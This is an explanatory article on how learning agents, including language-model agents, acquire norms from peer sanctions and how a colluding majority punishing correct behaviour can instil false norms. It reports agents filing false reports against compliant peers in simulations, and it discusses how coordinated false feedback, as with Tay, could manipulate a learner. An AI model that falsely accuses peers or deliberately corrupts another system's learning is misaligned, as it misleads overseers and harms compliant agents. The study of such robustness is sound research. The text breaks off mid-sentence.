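# Robustness of learned norms to majorities that punish correct behaviour

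## What makes a punishment false?

People learn much of what counts as acceptable behaviour from how others react, and researchers build artificial agents that learn in a similar way. Such an agent tries something, sees who approves and who objects, and adjusts. This works as long as the reactions are mostly right. If most of its peers punish correct behaviour, the agent learns the wrong norm, and the faster it learns, the sooner this happens. The robustness of learned norms is the degree to which an agent keeps a correct standard of behaviour despite such punishment.

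### The harvest case

Suppose ten software agents fish a lake that holds 2,000 fish and gains 300 each round. Each agent can take 30 fish per round without shrinking the stock, and the lake's operator has announced 30 as the limit. Agent A takes 30. The other nine take 50 each, so the total catch is 480 and the stock falls by 180. Seven of the nine then punish A for its small catch. Each fines A three points, where one fish is worth one point, and posts a message that A is letting the group down. The other two say nothing.

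*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates roughly this situation with 4 to 20 language-model agents that share a lake of 3,000 fish. The agents are given rules adapted from a United Nations code of conduct for responsible fishing, and they can message one another publicly and report one another for violations. The paper's terms also apply to the harvest case. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has seen and done so far. Reward is the number that the environment returns after the action. A's reward for the round is 30 − (7 × 3) = 9, while each of the others receives 50, so a learner guided only by reward would drift towards the behaviour that earns 50.

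A norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour in a group, either stated as a rule or implied by what the group approves and punishes. A sanction is any act by which one agent shows approval or disapproval of another, from a remark to a fine or expulsion, and a punishment is a negative sanction. The reference norm is the standard that determines whether A's catch is correct or a violation, and it is set independently of the punishers. Here it is the announced limit. A punishment is false if the punished act complies with the reference norm. The seven make up more than half of A's peers, so they are a colluding majority if they act together to give the same false feedback.

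*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, separates regimentation, which makes violations impossible by construction, from enforcement, which detects violations and sanctions them. Fishing nets that close at the thirtieth fish would be an example of regimentation. Only enforcement can sanction the wrong agent, but regimentation may limit what autonomous agents can decide for themselves, according to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024).

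### Where the lesson ends up

If A takes 50 in the next round, it may only be dodging the fines. Compliance means following a norm while sanctions or observers are present. Internalisation is a lasting change in the agent's memory, reward or weights that keeps it following the norm when it expects no sanction. (*An Agent-Centric Perspective* uses the word more loosely, for the phase in which an agent starts to use an adopted norm in its decisions at all.)

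People often comply with a norm first and internalise it later. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes how citizens who think a law misguided may at first obey it only where an enforcer could see them, but after enough repetition obey it even when alone. This can happen whether or not the law is good. A could likewise take 50 at first only when the seven are watching, and later even when alone on the lake. This would be wrongful internalisation, a lasting lesson that rests on false punishment.

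An agent can hold such a lesson in three places. The most accessible is its memory or prompt, the text that a language model reads before it acts. A line such as "small catches get you fined" can change the next action without changing the model, and deleting the line removes the lesson. The second is a reward term: the agent learns to predict disapproval and subtracts the prediction from its own score for an action, so a catch of 30 scores lower than a catch of 50 even when nobody is left to impose a fine. The third is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, which contain no line to delete. The learning algorithm determines how the feedback gets into each place.

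Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that memory and weights have counterparts in the human mind. They place explicit norms, which people can put into words, in memory, and implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a conversation partner, in the weights of a pattern-completing network. Repetition gradually moves a norm from memory to weights. Once there, it responds to further repetition but hardly at all to argument, and a sound argument is no more likely to change it than an unsound one. If they are right, a false lesson that has reached the weights will survive a good explanation of why it was false. This part of the theory rests largely on an analogy between language models and the brain, and they offer no experiment with false punishment. The theory also does not include the reward term, because they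 set out to explain norms without numerical reward.

### Mistake, custom, spite and collusion

Peers can punish a compliant agent without conspiring to do so. One neighbour may miscount A's catch as 60 and fine A in good faith. Another may fine A in retaliation for losing out to it in the previous round.

A harder case is a custom that A has never heard of. Suppose boats on this lake stay out of the northern bay while the fish spawn, and A catches its 30 fish there. The fines look baseless to A, but they enforce a real standard. The 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues retells an incident from the anthropologist Jean Briggs's stay with an Inuit group in northern Canada. She misread repeated warnings against public displays of emotion, and her hosts had to apply increasingly strong sanctions before she understood. An agent built to ignore unexplained punishment would have done worse than she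 did.

The obvious remedy for all of these is to ask more peers. They will outvote the peer that miscounted or holds a grudge, and they will confirm the custom, which is what A needed to know. Suppose peers judge independently, which collusion would prevent. If each is right four times in five, it punishes a real violation with probability 0.8 and a compliant act with probability 0.2. The chance that seven or more out of nine peers punish a compliant act is then about 3 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, each punishment multiplies the odds that A committed a violation by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each silence divides them by 4. Seven punishments and two silences multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, so an agent that began undecided should end up nearly certain that it did wrong.

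Now suppose the seven agreed beforehand. Their fines then carry at most as much information as one fine, and the odds that A did wrong come to 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼, or four to one that A did nothing wrong. The two calculations differ only in whether the punishers decided separately, which A may have no way to observe. A larger sample does not help. If 700 of 900 peers collude, about 740 give the false answer (the 700, plus one in five of the 200 honest peers), which is 82 per cent, and A only becomes surer of the wrong conclusion.

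Honest error can come close to this when it has a common source. If all nine peers rely on one faulty counter, they will all be wrong, and polling them will be as useless as polling colluders. But once someone repairs the counter, peers who mean well have reason to withdraw the charge, while the seven learn nothing new because they already knew the true catch.

Agents do give false feedback when it benefits them. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half of the agents were bad actors, some of them models fine-tuned on unrelated bad advice or insecure code. Under a simple mechanism that removed any reported agent, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones in two of the three environments, a social media market and a contest between chatbots. In the third, a fishing lake, the fine-tuned bad actors mostly reported real violations, because over-harvesting by others reduced their own catch.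 Agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports far more often. These results are evidence that false accusations arise, but only indirect evidence about colluding majorities, because the bad actors were half the population and rarely tried to coordinate, and because a report removed its target instead of teaching it anything.

### Who sets the standard?

So far, we have treated the limit of 30 as correct because the operator announced it. There is a serious argument that an announcement doesn't make a limit correct.

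In both papers, Leibo and colleagues define behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because others have done it before. It is generic if it holds among strangers across a society, not just within a family or a circle of friends. On this definition, a norm is only a regularity in who approves and disapproves of what. Its content is largely arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on, and no individual can change it alone.

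A punishment from the majority is then both evidence of what the norm is and a small addition to the precedent that makes it the norm. An agent that fines A for a small catch makes it slightly truer that this group fines small catches, whereas a witness who testifies that a traffic light was red has no effect on the light. Sanctions in this theory work largely by showing third parties what is acceptable, so the two silent agents on the lake also learn from A's fines.

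The formal version makes the point sharply. An actor is sensitive to a sanction s if adding memories of s to its record of an action a lowers the probability of a:

p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m))

Here o is what the actor observes, m is its memory, m′ is the same memory with the sanction added, and z is the working context the actor builds from them. The condition does not depend on whether anyone deserved the sanction. An actor that satisfies the condition will move away from a catch of 30 after the seven fines, and by the theory's standards that actor has functioned properly.

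The 2024 paper contains an example much like the harvest case. A road sign sets the limit at 65 miles per hour, but everyone follows an implicit norm of driving at 75. When someone honks at a driver doing 65, the driver speeds up. Leibo and colleagues treat the sign and the honking as two reasons for action, either of which may decide how someone acts on a given day, and see no need to call the honk a mistake.

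Strictly applied, the definition implies that the seven agents' fines do not yet express a norm, because a pact made this morning has no weight of precedent and a pact among seven acquaintances has narrow scope. The fines could come to express one if newcomers see small catches punished and punish them in turn because that is what one does here, until nobody remembers the pact. Leibo and colleagues (2026) conjecture that new members of a population will adopt its existing norms and that populations will tend to keep them. They also cite experiments by Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to shift a whole group to a new convention. Those experiments concerned conventions without punishment, but seven in ten is well above that share.

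The theory also does not imply that norms are good. The 2024 paper denies that "appropriate" corresponds neatly to "morally good" and gives slavery as an example of an order that people once considered appropriate. Someone who accepts the theory can say that the lake has a norm of overfishing and that the norm is terrible, but they cannot easily say that the seven are mistaken about what the norm is.

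A designer can set a standard that doesn't depend on the accusers. Ye and Steinhardt fix a set of norms in advance, tell the agents what they are, and assume a function V that reads the record of an agent's conduct and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. V takes no input from the accusers. It returns 0 for A's catch whether none of A's peers object or all nine do, so every report against A is false. In practice, they used a language model as V and counted only its clear verdicts as violations. A more expensive judge agreed with the model on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and the comparison showed that the model missed violations more often than it wrongly flagged them. As they note, their figures for violations are therefore conservative. But the same bias must inflate the count of false reports, because some of those reports were probably against real offenders. Someone or something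 still has to apply an independent standard, and the component that does so, the norm checker, can make mistakes.

The two views disagree less often than one might expect. Leibo and colleagues discuss Tay, the chatbot that a coordinated subset of users taught to speak inappropriately in 2016, and recommend checking whether a user is a trustworthy communicator of the norm before updating on that user's feedback. So they too recognise false feedback, which they treat as feedback that misrepresents what the community really sanctions. This definition covers punishment by a colluding minority, and may even cover the seven if the lake is a small corner of a larger fishing community that would condemn them. It stops working when the colluders make up most of the relevant community and persist for long enough. In that case, their punishments are false only by the designer's standard.

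A strong reply in defence of the sanctioning view is that legitimate change looks much like false punishment to the agent being punished. A group that stops tolerating smoking in public starts by punishing people for what was acceptable last year, and an agent that dismissed every such punishment as false would keep following last year's norms. The reply is weaker for laws, because they come with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, about how to change the other rules. If the lake has a procedure for amending the limit, the seven can use it, and fining A while the limit stands is not reform. Customs have no such procedure, so the reply still holds for them.

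*Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent built on a position in between. The agent predicts whether the community will criticise an action and whether a given institution will, and it infers from the community's behaviour which institution has authority. In one experiment, the only institution had no authority. As more of the surrounding agents ignored it, the learning agent learned to disobey it, which was correct in that setting. On the lake, the same skill would probably lead to a catch of 50, because nine agents out of ten ignore the announced limit and the agent would conclude that the announcement has no authority.

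Whether a punishment is false thus depends on the reference norm. The seven fines are false when judged by the operator's limit, but correct when judged by a custom of large catches, if one has actually formed. In that case, an agent that kept to 30 would have failed to learn the custom.

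## How do agents learn norms from punishment?

From here on, the operator's limit of 30 fish is the reference norm, so the seven fines against agent A are false. The damage they do depends on the rule A uses to learn from reactions. Under some rules, a false fine distorts only one number in A's memory, while under others it also changes what the bystanders punish.

### A running average

The simplest learner keeps one number for each action, an estimate v of how far the group approves of it. To keep the arithmetic round, give A ten peers instead of nine. A peer that fines A for its catch counts as 0, a peer that doesn't counts as 1, and s is the mean of the ten. After each round A updates its estimate:

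v ← v + 0.1(s − v)

After each round, the estimate v moves a tenth of the way towards the latest feedback, s. Suppose A keeps to 30 fish as long as v is at least 0.5. Earlier rounds among mostly honest peers have left v at 0.9. Then seven of the ten start to fine A every round, so s = 0.3. The estimate drops to 0.84 after the first of these rounds, 0.65 after the fifth and 0.51 after the tenth. After the eleventh it falls to 0.49, and A switches to a larger catch.

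After n rounds v equals 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0.3, the share of peers that do not punish. If only five of the ten peers collude, v never falls below 0.5. Six colluders push it below 0.5 in 16 rounds, and ten do so in 6. With a smaller step of 0.01, seven colluders would need 110 rounds, but v would still tend to 0.3.

The false punishment enters the rule through s. The rule has no term for whether A deserved the fine, and it gives ten coordinated reactions the same weight as ten independent ones.

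The switch also cuts A off from the evidence that could correct its mistake. One round of unanimous approval would raise v from 0.49 to 0.54, enough to bring A back to taking 30. But A no longer takes 30, so nobody reacts to it, and v stays at 0.49 even after the colluders have gone. Only an agent that occasionally retries an abandoned action would find out that the fines have stopped.

### Learning to punish as the group does

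Most methods for learning norms from sanctions come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared game. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent a neural-network classifier that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent sees in others.

In one of the two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if it settles on one, but every agent would rather eat than plant. Agents can also zap one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it, and a marked agent loses 10 points if it is hit again. Whenever one agent has another in range, a public record lists firing as disapproval and not firing as approval.

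Each agent trains its classifier on this record. Let Ψ be the predicted probability of punishment in some situation, and q the share of cases in which the group really did punish. The average training loss is then

−q log Ψ − (1 − q) log(1 − Ψ)

which is smallest when Ψ = q. A well-trained classifier therefore outputs the frequency of past punishment, which would be 0.7 for A's small catches. The agent next receives a bonus for zapping in situations where Ψ is at least 0.5, and a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for zapping where it is lower.

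With this bonus, one colour came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more in total, although they zapped one another about as often as before. Chance partly determined which colour spread. In some runs the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Once classifiers have learned from early blue planters who punish free-riders, the group tends to stay with blue.

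A false punishment affects this learner in two ways. The hit penalizes A, which teaches it to avoid whatever it was doing, and the event adds a label to the record on which every agent trains. Because the bonus changes sign at 0.5, when a majority punishes small catches, bystanders gain by punishing them too. A itself would earn the bonus by zapping the next agent that takes 30. With the running average, false punishments mislead only the agent that keeps the average, whereas with the classifier they can turn the victim and the witnesses into punishers.

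Vinitsky and colleagues would not call this an error, because in their model past sanctions by the group "entirely" determine what counts as a transgression, and no action has an objective normative status. Agents also zapped rivals to get at berries, and those hits went into the training data as disapproval. The classifier treats every zap as equally authoritative, unlike the agent in *Normative Modules*, which learns which institution to heed.

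Vinitsky and colleagues stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in their second game, where agents clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. They could not establish why, but they offer two explanations. Agents may have taken up useful work faster than others lost the habit of zapping them, so the classifiers learned from stray hits to recommend punishing cooperators. Or the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat free-riding once nobody did it any more. If the first explanation is right, false punishment overturned a useful norm without any agents conspiring to overturn it.

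Freezing the classifier is a crude defence because it makes permanent whatever the classifier has already learned from a hostile majority. If the majority turns hostile only after the freeze, it cannot change the classifier, but it can still change A's behaviour because A is penalised when it is hit.

### Pointless rules

An experiment on useless taboos suggests that A could leave the group worse off by disregarding any punishment that seems to serve no purpose. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, let agents forage among 24 types of berry, one of them poisonous. A berry is worth 4 points, but 100 steps after an agent eats the poisonous type, each further berry gives it only 1 point. Trial-and-error learners struggle to trace that loss to one berry among the many they have eaten.

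A taboo can spare agents this trouble. In one condition, an agent that eats the poisonous berry appears to the others to change colour. An agent that zaps one whose colour has changed loses 20 points and gains 35, while the target loses 35. Another condition adds a "silly rule", a taboo on one harmless berry with the same colour change and payoffs.

With the extra taboo, agents learned to punish violations and avoid forbidden berries faster and more reliably, and they were better off in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected this because aiming the beam and recognising a violator are skills, and more taboos give agents more practice at them. An agent that has learned to punish eaters of the harmless berry can apply the same skills to eaters of the poisonous one.

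So groundless punishment can do some good, but it was not false punishment in the sense used here, because the rules prohibited the harmless berry and the environment coloured only agents that had broken them. False punishment in this game means shooting an uncoloured agent. The shooter loses 20 points and gets no reward, so agents have a reason to unlearn it, whereas the seven on the lake face no such penalty.

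The experiment does show why seeming pointless is poor evidence that a norm is false. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American groups that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The cooks generally can't explain the custom beyond calling it a tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. If the cooks scolded an outsider for leaving out the ash, the outsider would see no purpose in the scolding.

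### Belief and motive

The learners described so far tend to avoid or punish certain acts, but they have no explicit rules. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that infer rules, such as a duty on cleaners to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. The learner starts with a low probability for each of 68 candidate rules. Each time another agent acts, the learner works out how likely that act would be if a given rule held, and updates the rule's probability using Bayes' theorem. For example, self-interest does not explain why an agent would walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, so a rule against taking them becomes more probable.

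What the agent does with a probable rule is a separate matter. It maximises an adjusted reward

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν)

where R is the ordinary reward, the sum runs over the rules ν that the act would break, P(ν) is the agent's probability that the rule is in force, and C(ν) is a cost that represents how much the agent minds breaking it. P is what the agent has learned about the content of the norms. C is its motive to obey them, which a designer can set.

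The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. When five rules were in force, it identified 83 per cent of them, and it learned most of them within those 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn from reward alone needed millions. But only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real. An agent can thus acquire a false norm without anyone trying to teach it one. For example, the other agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden at such times.

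These experiments did not include punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note in their discussion that a sanction would supply both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. In the equation, a false fine would therefore raise P for a rule against small catches and lower R by three points. These effects can occur separately. If P stays low, A will take 50 only to avoid the fines, which is compliance without internalisation. The running average cannot represent this case because it has only one number for both effects.

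Even when the two are separated, the agent can still form a false belief. It assumes that everyone shares one set of norms and mostly follows it, and peers who have agreed on a false account of the norms fit that assumption very well. If the designer has also set C high, so that the agent obeys whatever it believes, it will act on a false belief even when it is alone.

A false prohibition may also outlive the agents who introduced it. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river faded, partly because novices saw fewer examples of them. The experiment did not test whether false prohibitions spread in the same way as real ones, but if they do, a rule against small catches could persist after the last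 colluder has died.

### Shame and guilt

People often punish each other with just a look or a tone of voice, and some artificial agents learn from similar signals. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) simulated 400 agents that queue outside a grocery store with room for eight. An agent that sees someone jump the queue shows negative emotion towards the offender. The offender feels shame or guilt, which acts as an internal penalty, and agents surrounded by negative emotion tend to comply. Tzeng and colleagues report that agents comply more, and their society is better off, when they take emotional responses into account.

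The design assumes that agents express "true and honest emotions" and perceive one another's correctly. An observer's anger depends on whether the other agent broke the norm, so nobody in the simulation glares at an agent that is waiting its turn. But receiving a negative emotion triggers shame whether or not the receiver did anything wrong, so if agents could fake emotions, feigned anger would work as well as real anger. Colluders would also lose nothing by glaring, whereas in the berry game an agent loses 20 points for shooting an innocent forager.

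An alternative is to tie guilt to harm instead of to anyone's reaction. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner. They estimated how much more a person's happiness fell when a partner lost out because of that person's choice than when the partner had made the choice. They used this difference, w = 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty for artificial agents. An agent that gambles on behalf of a partner loses w times the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of the lottery's average payoff.

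The trained agents chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the 48.4 per cent of the human participants. Agents without guilt chose it 10.1 per cent of the time, and agents with a guilt weight of 1 chose it 39.8 per cent of the time. The difference from agents without guilt is large, but the evidence for the estimated weight of 1.118 is weak. Its standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and each setting had only one training run, so the gap between 1 and 1.118 may be noise.

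False punishment cannot directly trigger this kind of guilt, because the guilt penalty depends only on what happened to a partner's payoff. The seven can fine A or glare at it, but A's small catch took nothing from anyone. The fines would still reduce A's ordinary reward, and peers could exploit the guilt if A had to rely on their reports of their own losses. An agent that feels guilty only about measurable losses will also never learn from a reprimand that the northern bay is off limits during spawning.

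### How language models revise their beliefs

Agents built on language models can read a situation and put a rule into words, so they might learn norms more as people do. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where all six to ten agents, including the newcomer, are subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot know them from its training. They cover which areas or doors an agent may use, how and when it may move, what shape a queue must take, and who may claim which seats.

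The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm while running its own errands. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then acts on its final belief, which it can no longer revise, in six test episodes, three on the same floor plan and three on new ones. The 50 norms give 300 test episodes in total. A test counts as a joint success if the newcomer finishes its errands without breaking the norm.

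The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, achieved joint success in 55.3 per cent of tests on the familiar floor plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 44.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 per cent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm. The best human attempts, tested on a random half of the norms, reached 88 per cent.

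The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their stated beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this belief over the next 56 steps, although it saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted it and went unpunished. It revised this belief only when it received a red X itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both sources.

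This pattern probably makes a targeted agent easy to mislead. Suppose the seven fine only A, although another boat also takes 30. That boat is A's best evidence that the fines don't express a rule against small catches. A learner that gives most weight to its own fines and almost none to unpunished behaviour by others will miss this evidence. Early targeting may be especially effective, because the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models continued to break norms and receive sanctions. The same resistance to later evidence could, however, protect a model that learned the correct norm before its peers began punishing it.

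Both predictions are inferences. In NormGym, the other agents follow scripts, and the environment computes every sanction from the hidden norm, so a model that trusts its own red X is never misled by a false sanction. A test of the predictions would give the newcomer a red X for compliant moves but give none to other agents who make the same moves.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness by fine-tuning a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its joint success on norms it had not trained on rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but its beliefs still barely changed in response to what other agents did.

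### How long earlier lessons last

An agent rarely meets a hostile majority in its first rounds. It may already have spent hundreds of rounds among honest peers, and whether those rounds protect it depends on how it stores them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) analyses this question with a mathematical model. In the model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and learns from which choice its environment rewards. The paper uses the term "socialisation" for this process when the rewards reflect human judgments.

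Take a situation in which humans always reward the rule. The agent meets it h times among humans and then n times in a training environment that rewards only task completion. If it counts all of its experience equally and started out undecided, its probability of breaking the rule is

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

This reaches one half when n = h, so a hundred correct lessons take a hundred contrary ones to reverse. An agent with finite memory, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation, lacks this protection. With a fraction of 0.1, its update is the running average from the lake example, and seven contrary lessons reverse what it has learned, however many correct ones came before.

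| Memory | Correct lessons first | Contrary lessons until reversal | Contrary lessons until a first violation is likelier than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Running average, step 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Running average, step 0.1 | No limit | 7 | 5 |

A held out for 11 rounds on the lake, longer than the seven in the table, because three of its ten peers still approved. With a full count, those three would help much more. After 100 rounds of unanimous approval, A's average approval would stay above one half for about 250 rounds of collusion, because A would still receive 0.3 approval in each hostile round.

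The last column of the table is less reassuring, because an agent that chooses probabilistically will commit single violations long before it breaks the rule most of the time. The time to the first violation grows only with the square root of the agent's experience, and it is even shorter when many copies of the agent act at once.

A strong initial conviction can add to the protection, depending on its form. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that starts with the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favour of the rule. After 100 more supporting observations, reversing its belief takes about 10,100 contrary ones. They compare it with an agent that is 99 per cent sure the rule has no exceptions and otherwise undecided. One contrary observation refutes "no exceptions", after which this agent is as easy to reverse as one that started with no conviction. A single false punishment could presumably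 do the same to an agent that treats its norm as exceptionless. A hard prohibition, which no experience can change, would resist any majority, but it would also resist correction if the designer had got the rule wrong.

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks to see whether they behave as the model predicts. Some networks trained only on the latest observation, while others also replayed their whole history. All first had about 139 lessons in each situation from a simulated human environment. Without replay, networks that predicted which action the environment would reward broke the rule with a probability above 0.97 after 3.5 contrary lessons per situation. With full replay, that probability was only 0.12 after 21 contrary lessons.

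Replay preserves bad lessons just as well as good ones. When the task-only training came first, with about 14 lessons per situation, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after ten times as much human training. The network without replay fell below that level almost at once. A long memory therefore protects an agent that meets honest peers before colluders, but it makes wrongful internalisation harder to undo in an agent that starts out among colluders.

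The model does not include peers who punish, and Brennan and colleagues assume that the agent accurately observes which action its environment rewards. The model therefore bears only indirectly on false punishment, although they do warn that a manipulated environment can socialise an agent towards bad behaviour as effectively as a good one can towards good behaviour. They have not shown that large language models keep or lose lessons in this way, and only propose an experiment to test it. An open-weight model would go through human feedback and task-only training in both orders, with and without replay. Starting with task-only training would make it possible to measure how much human feedback it takes to undo a bad lesson.

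## Why would a majority punish correct behaviour?

So far, the seven agents on the lake have fined A only because the example required it. In real groups, some members punish correct behaviour to get ahead of a rival or take revenge, some sincerely enforce a harmful norm, and some join in because they fear what will happen if they don't. How to stop the punishment depends on the motive, because repealing a bad norm will not calm a vengeful player, and someone who believes in the norm will not be persuaded by a truce.

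### Punishing the generous

Most of the human evidence comes from the public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing one token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. In one version of the game, players then saw what the others had contributed and could anonymously pay one token to deduct three from another player.

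If the reference norm is to raise the group's total earnings, contributing is correct. Herrmann and colleagues call a punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Players in Boston and Melbourne spent the least on antisocial punishment, while those in some other cities punished generous players as harshly as free-riders. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90), averaging 18 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

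In the cities where participants later spent most on antisocial punishment, they already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had punished. But among groups that started at the same level, those with more antisocial punishment still contributed less afterwards. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

Some punishments labelled antisocial were aimed at free-riders. For example, if two players each contribute 2 tokens out of 20 and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some of these punishers wanted the target to contribute more.

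Revenge probably explains much of the rest. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weak or statistically insignificant in the other nine. Players never learned who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects because they had the most reason to punish free-riders. Revenge can therefore hit a cooperator who has never punished anyone. On the lake, an overfisher might fine A in revenge for a fine that another careful boat had imposed.

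Punishment also let a player gain on a rival, since giving up one token to take three from the rival narrowed or widened the gap by two tokens in the punisher's favour, whatever the rival had contributed. Herrmann and colleagues mention this motive but did not isolate it. The false reports filed by Ye and Steinhardt's competing agents are more direct evidence for it. Resentment might explain why the seven want A to catch more fish. A desire for more fish cannot explain it, because every fish that A leaves in the water is still there for them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that low contributors may punish a do-gooder who makes them look bad.

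### When contributing does harm

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the return from the pot so that each unit contributed paid only 0.2 units to each of the four players. The contributor lost 0.8 units and the other three gained 0.6 between them, so the group lost a fifth of whatever its members contributed. The correct contribution, judged by total earnings, was zero. In a neutral version, the pot paid each player 0.25 per unit, and the group neither gained nor lost.

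The 232 students played 20 rounds, and half of the groups could punish at the same price as before. In the harmful version, players contributed an average of 3.4 units per round when they could punish one another and 0.7 when they could not. In the neutral version, the averages were 5.6 and 1.6. Over 20 rounds of the harmful version, the extra 2.7 units per round cost each player 10.8 units, before counting the cost of punishment.

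Revenge is an unlikely explanation because the computer reshuffled the players' labels every round. Revenge would also have fallen on the high contributors, who did most of the punishing, but most of the punishment fell on the low contributors.

To find out whether a norm existed, Abbink and colleagues asked 115 people to rate how appropriate each possible contribution was in the harmful version. They paid a bonus for matching the most common answer, so that people would report what they thought others believed. More than half rated a contribution of zero, the only one that cost the group nothing, as very inappropriate. Among 30 raters who first saw records of real games with punishment, those who saw more punishment rated zero as more inappropriate. This is consistent with punishment teaching bystanders the norm, although the records may also have differed in other ways.

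A selfish player might also have punished to extort contributions. The punisher earns 0.2 units from each unit that someone else adds to the pot, and so recovers the cost of a one-unit punishment once its target has contributed five more units. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that extortion would fit their survey, in which punishers mostly said they wanted fairness or higher contributions. The ratings show that a norm existed, which makes extortion less necessary as an explanation but does not rule it out.

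This experiment took place in Melbourne, where students had been among the least antisocial punishers in the earlier study. Here too, low contributors received most of the punishment, which helped the group when contributions increased its money and harmed it when they reduced it. A majority can therefore punish correct behaviour without ill will, because it still follows a norm that no longer suits the circumstances. The parallel with A is imperfect. A gives up fish for the group's sake, but the students who contributed nothing also kept more money for themselves, which probably looked like greed to their peers.

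### Norms that few people want

Some people sanction others in ways they themselves disapprove of. In *Anti-Social Norms*, Fergusson, Guerra and Robinson (2024) studied the Colombian saying "don't be a toad", which tells people to mind their own business when they see someone misbehave. In their experiments with 408 students, a sender could give a receiver up to half of 100 tokens. In some sessions, a third player could pay one token to take three from the sender. In others, a sender who had lost tokens this way could also reply "mind your own business" at no cost to anyone.

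Senders gave 25 tokens on average when nobody could punish them, 32.2 when the third player could punish them, and 26.7 when the third player could also send a rebuke. The option to rebuke therefore removed most of the increase in giving that punishment had produced. Third players had to state in advance how they would punish each possible division. For a sender who gave nothing, they set a penalty of about 20 tokens when they could only punish, and 13.3 when they could also send a rebuke.

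More than 80 per cent of the receivers and third players judged the message inappropriate, yet about 55 per cent of receivers expected most punished senders to use it. Fergusson and colleagues call a norm anti-social when most people disapprove of it but expect a majority to follow it. However, only 14 per cent of senders used the message in the first round, and about a third used it at least once in five rounds. It is also unclear whether this expectation restrained the third players, since Fergusson and colleagues asked only receivers about it.

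The message is a mild false punishment because it rebukes someone for enforcing a fair division. On the lake, a similar remark might be enough to keep the two silent agents from defending A.

The Colombian students knew that others disapproved of the message. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulate a population that comes to enforce a norm almost everyone privately rejects, because its members see only one another's public behaviour. Each agent has a conviction S, the strength with which it supports or opposes the norm. Let p be the share of its neighbours that enforce the norm minus the share that enforce the opposite. An opponent of the norm then

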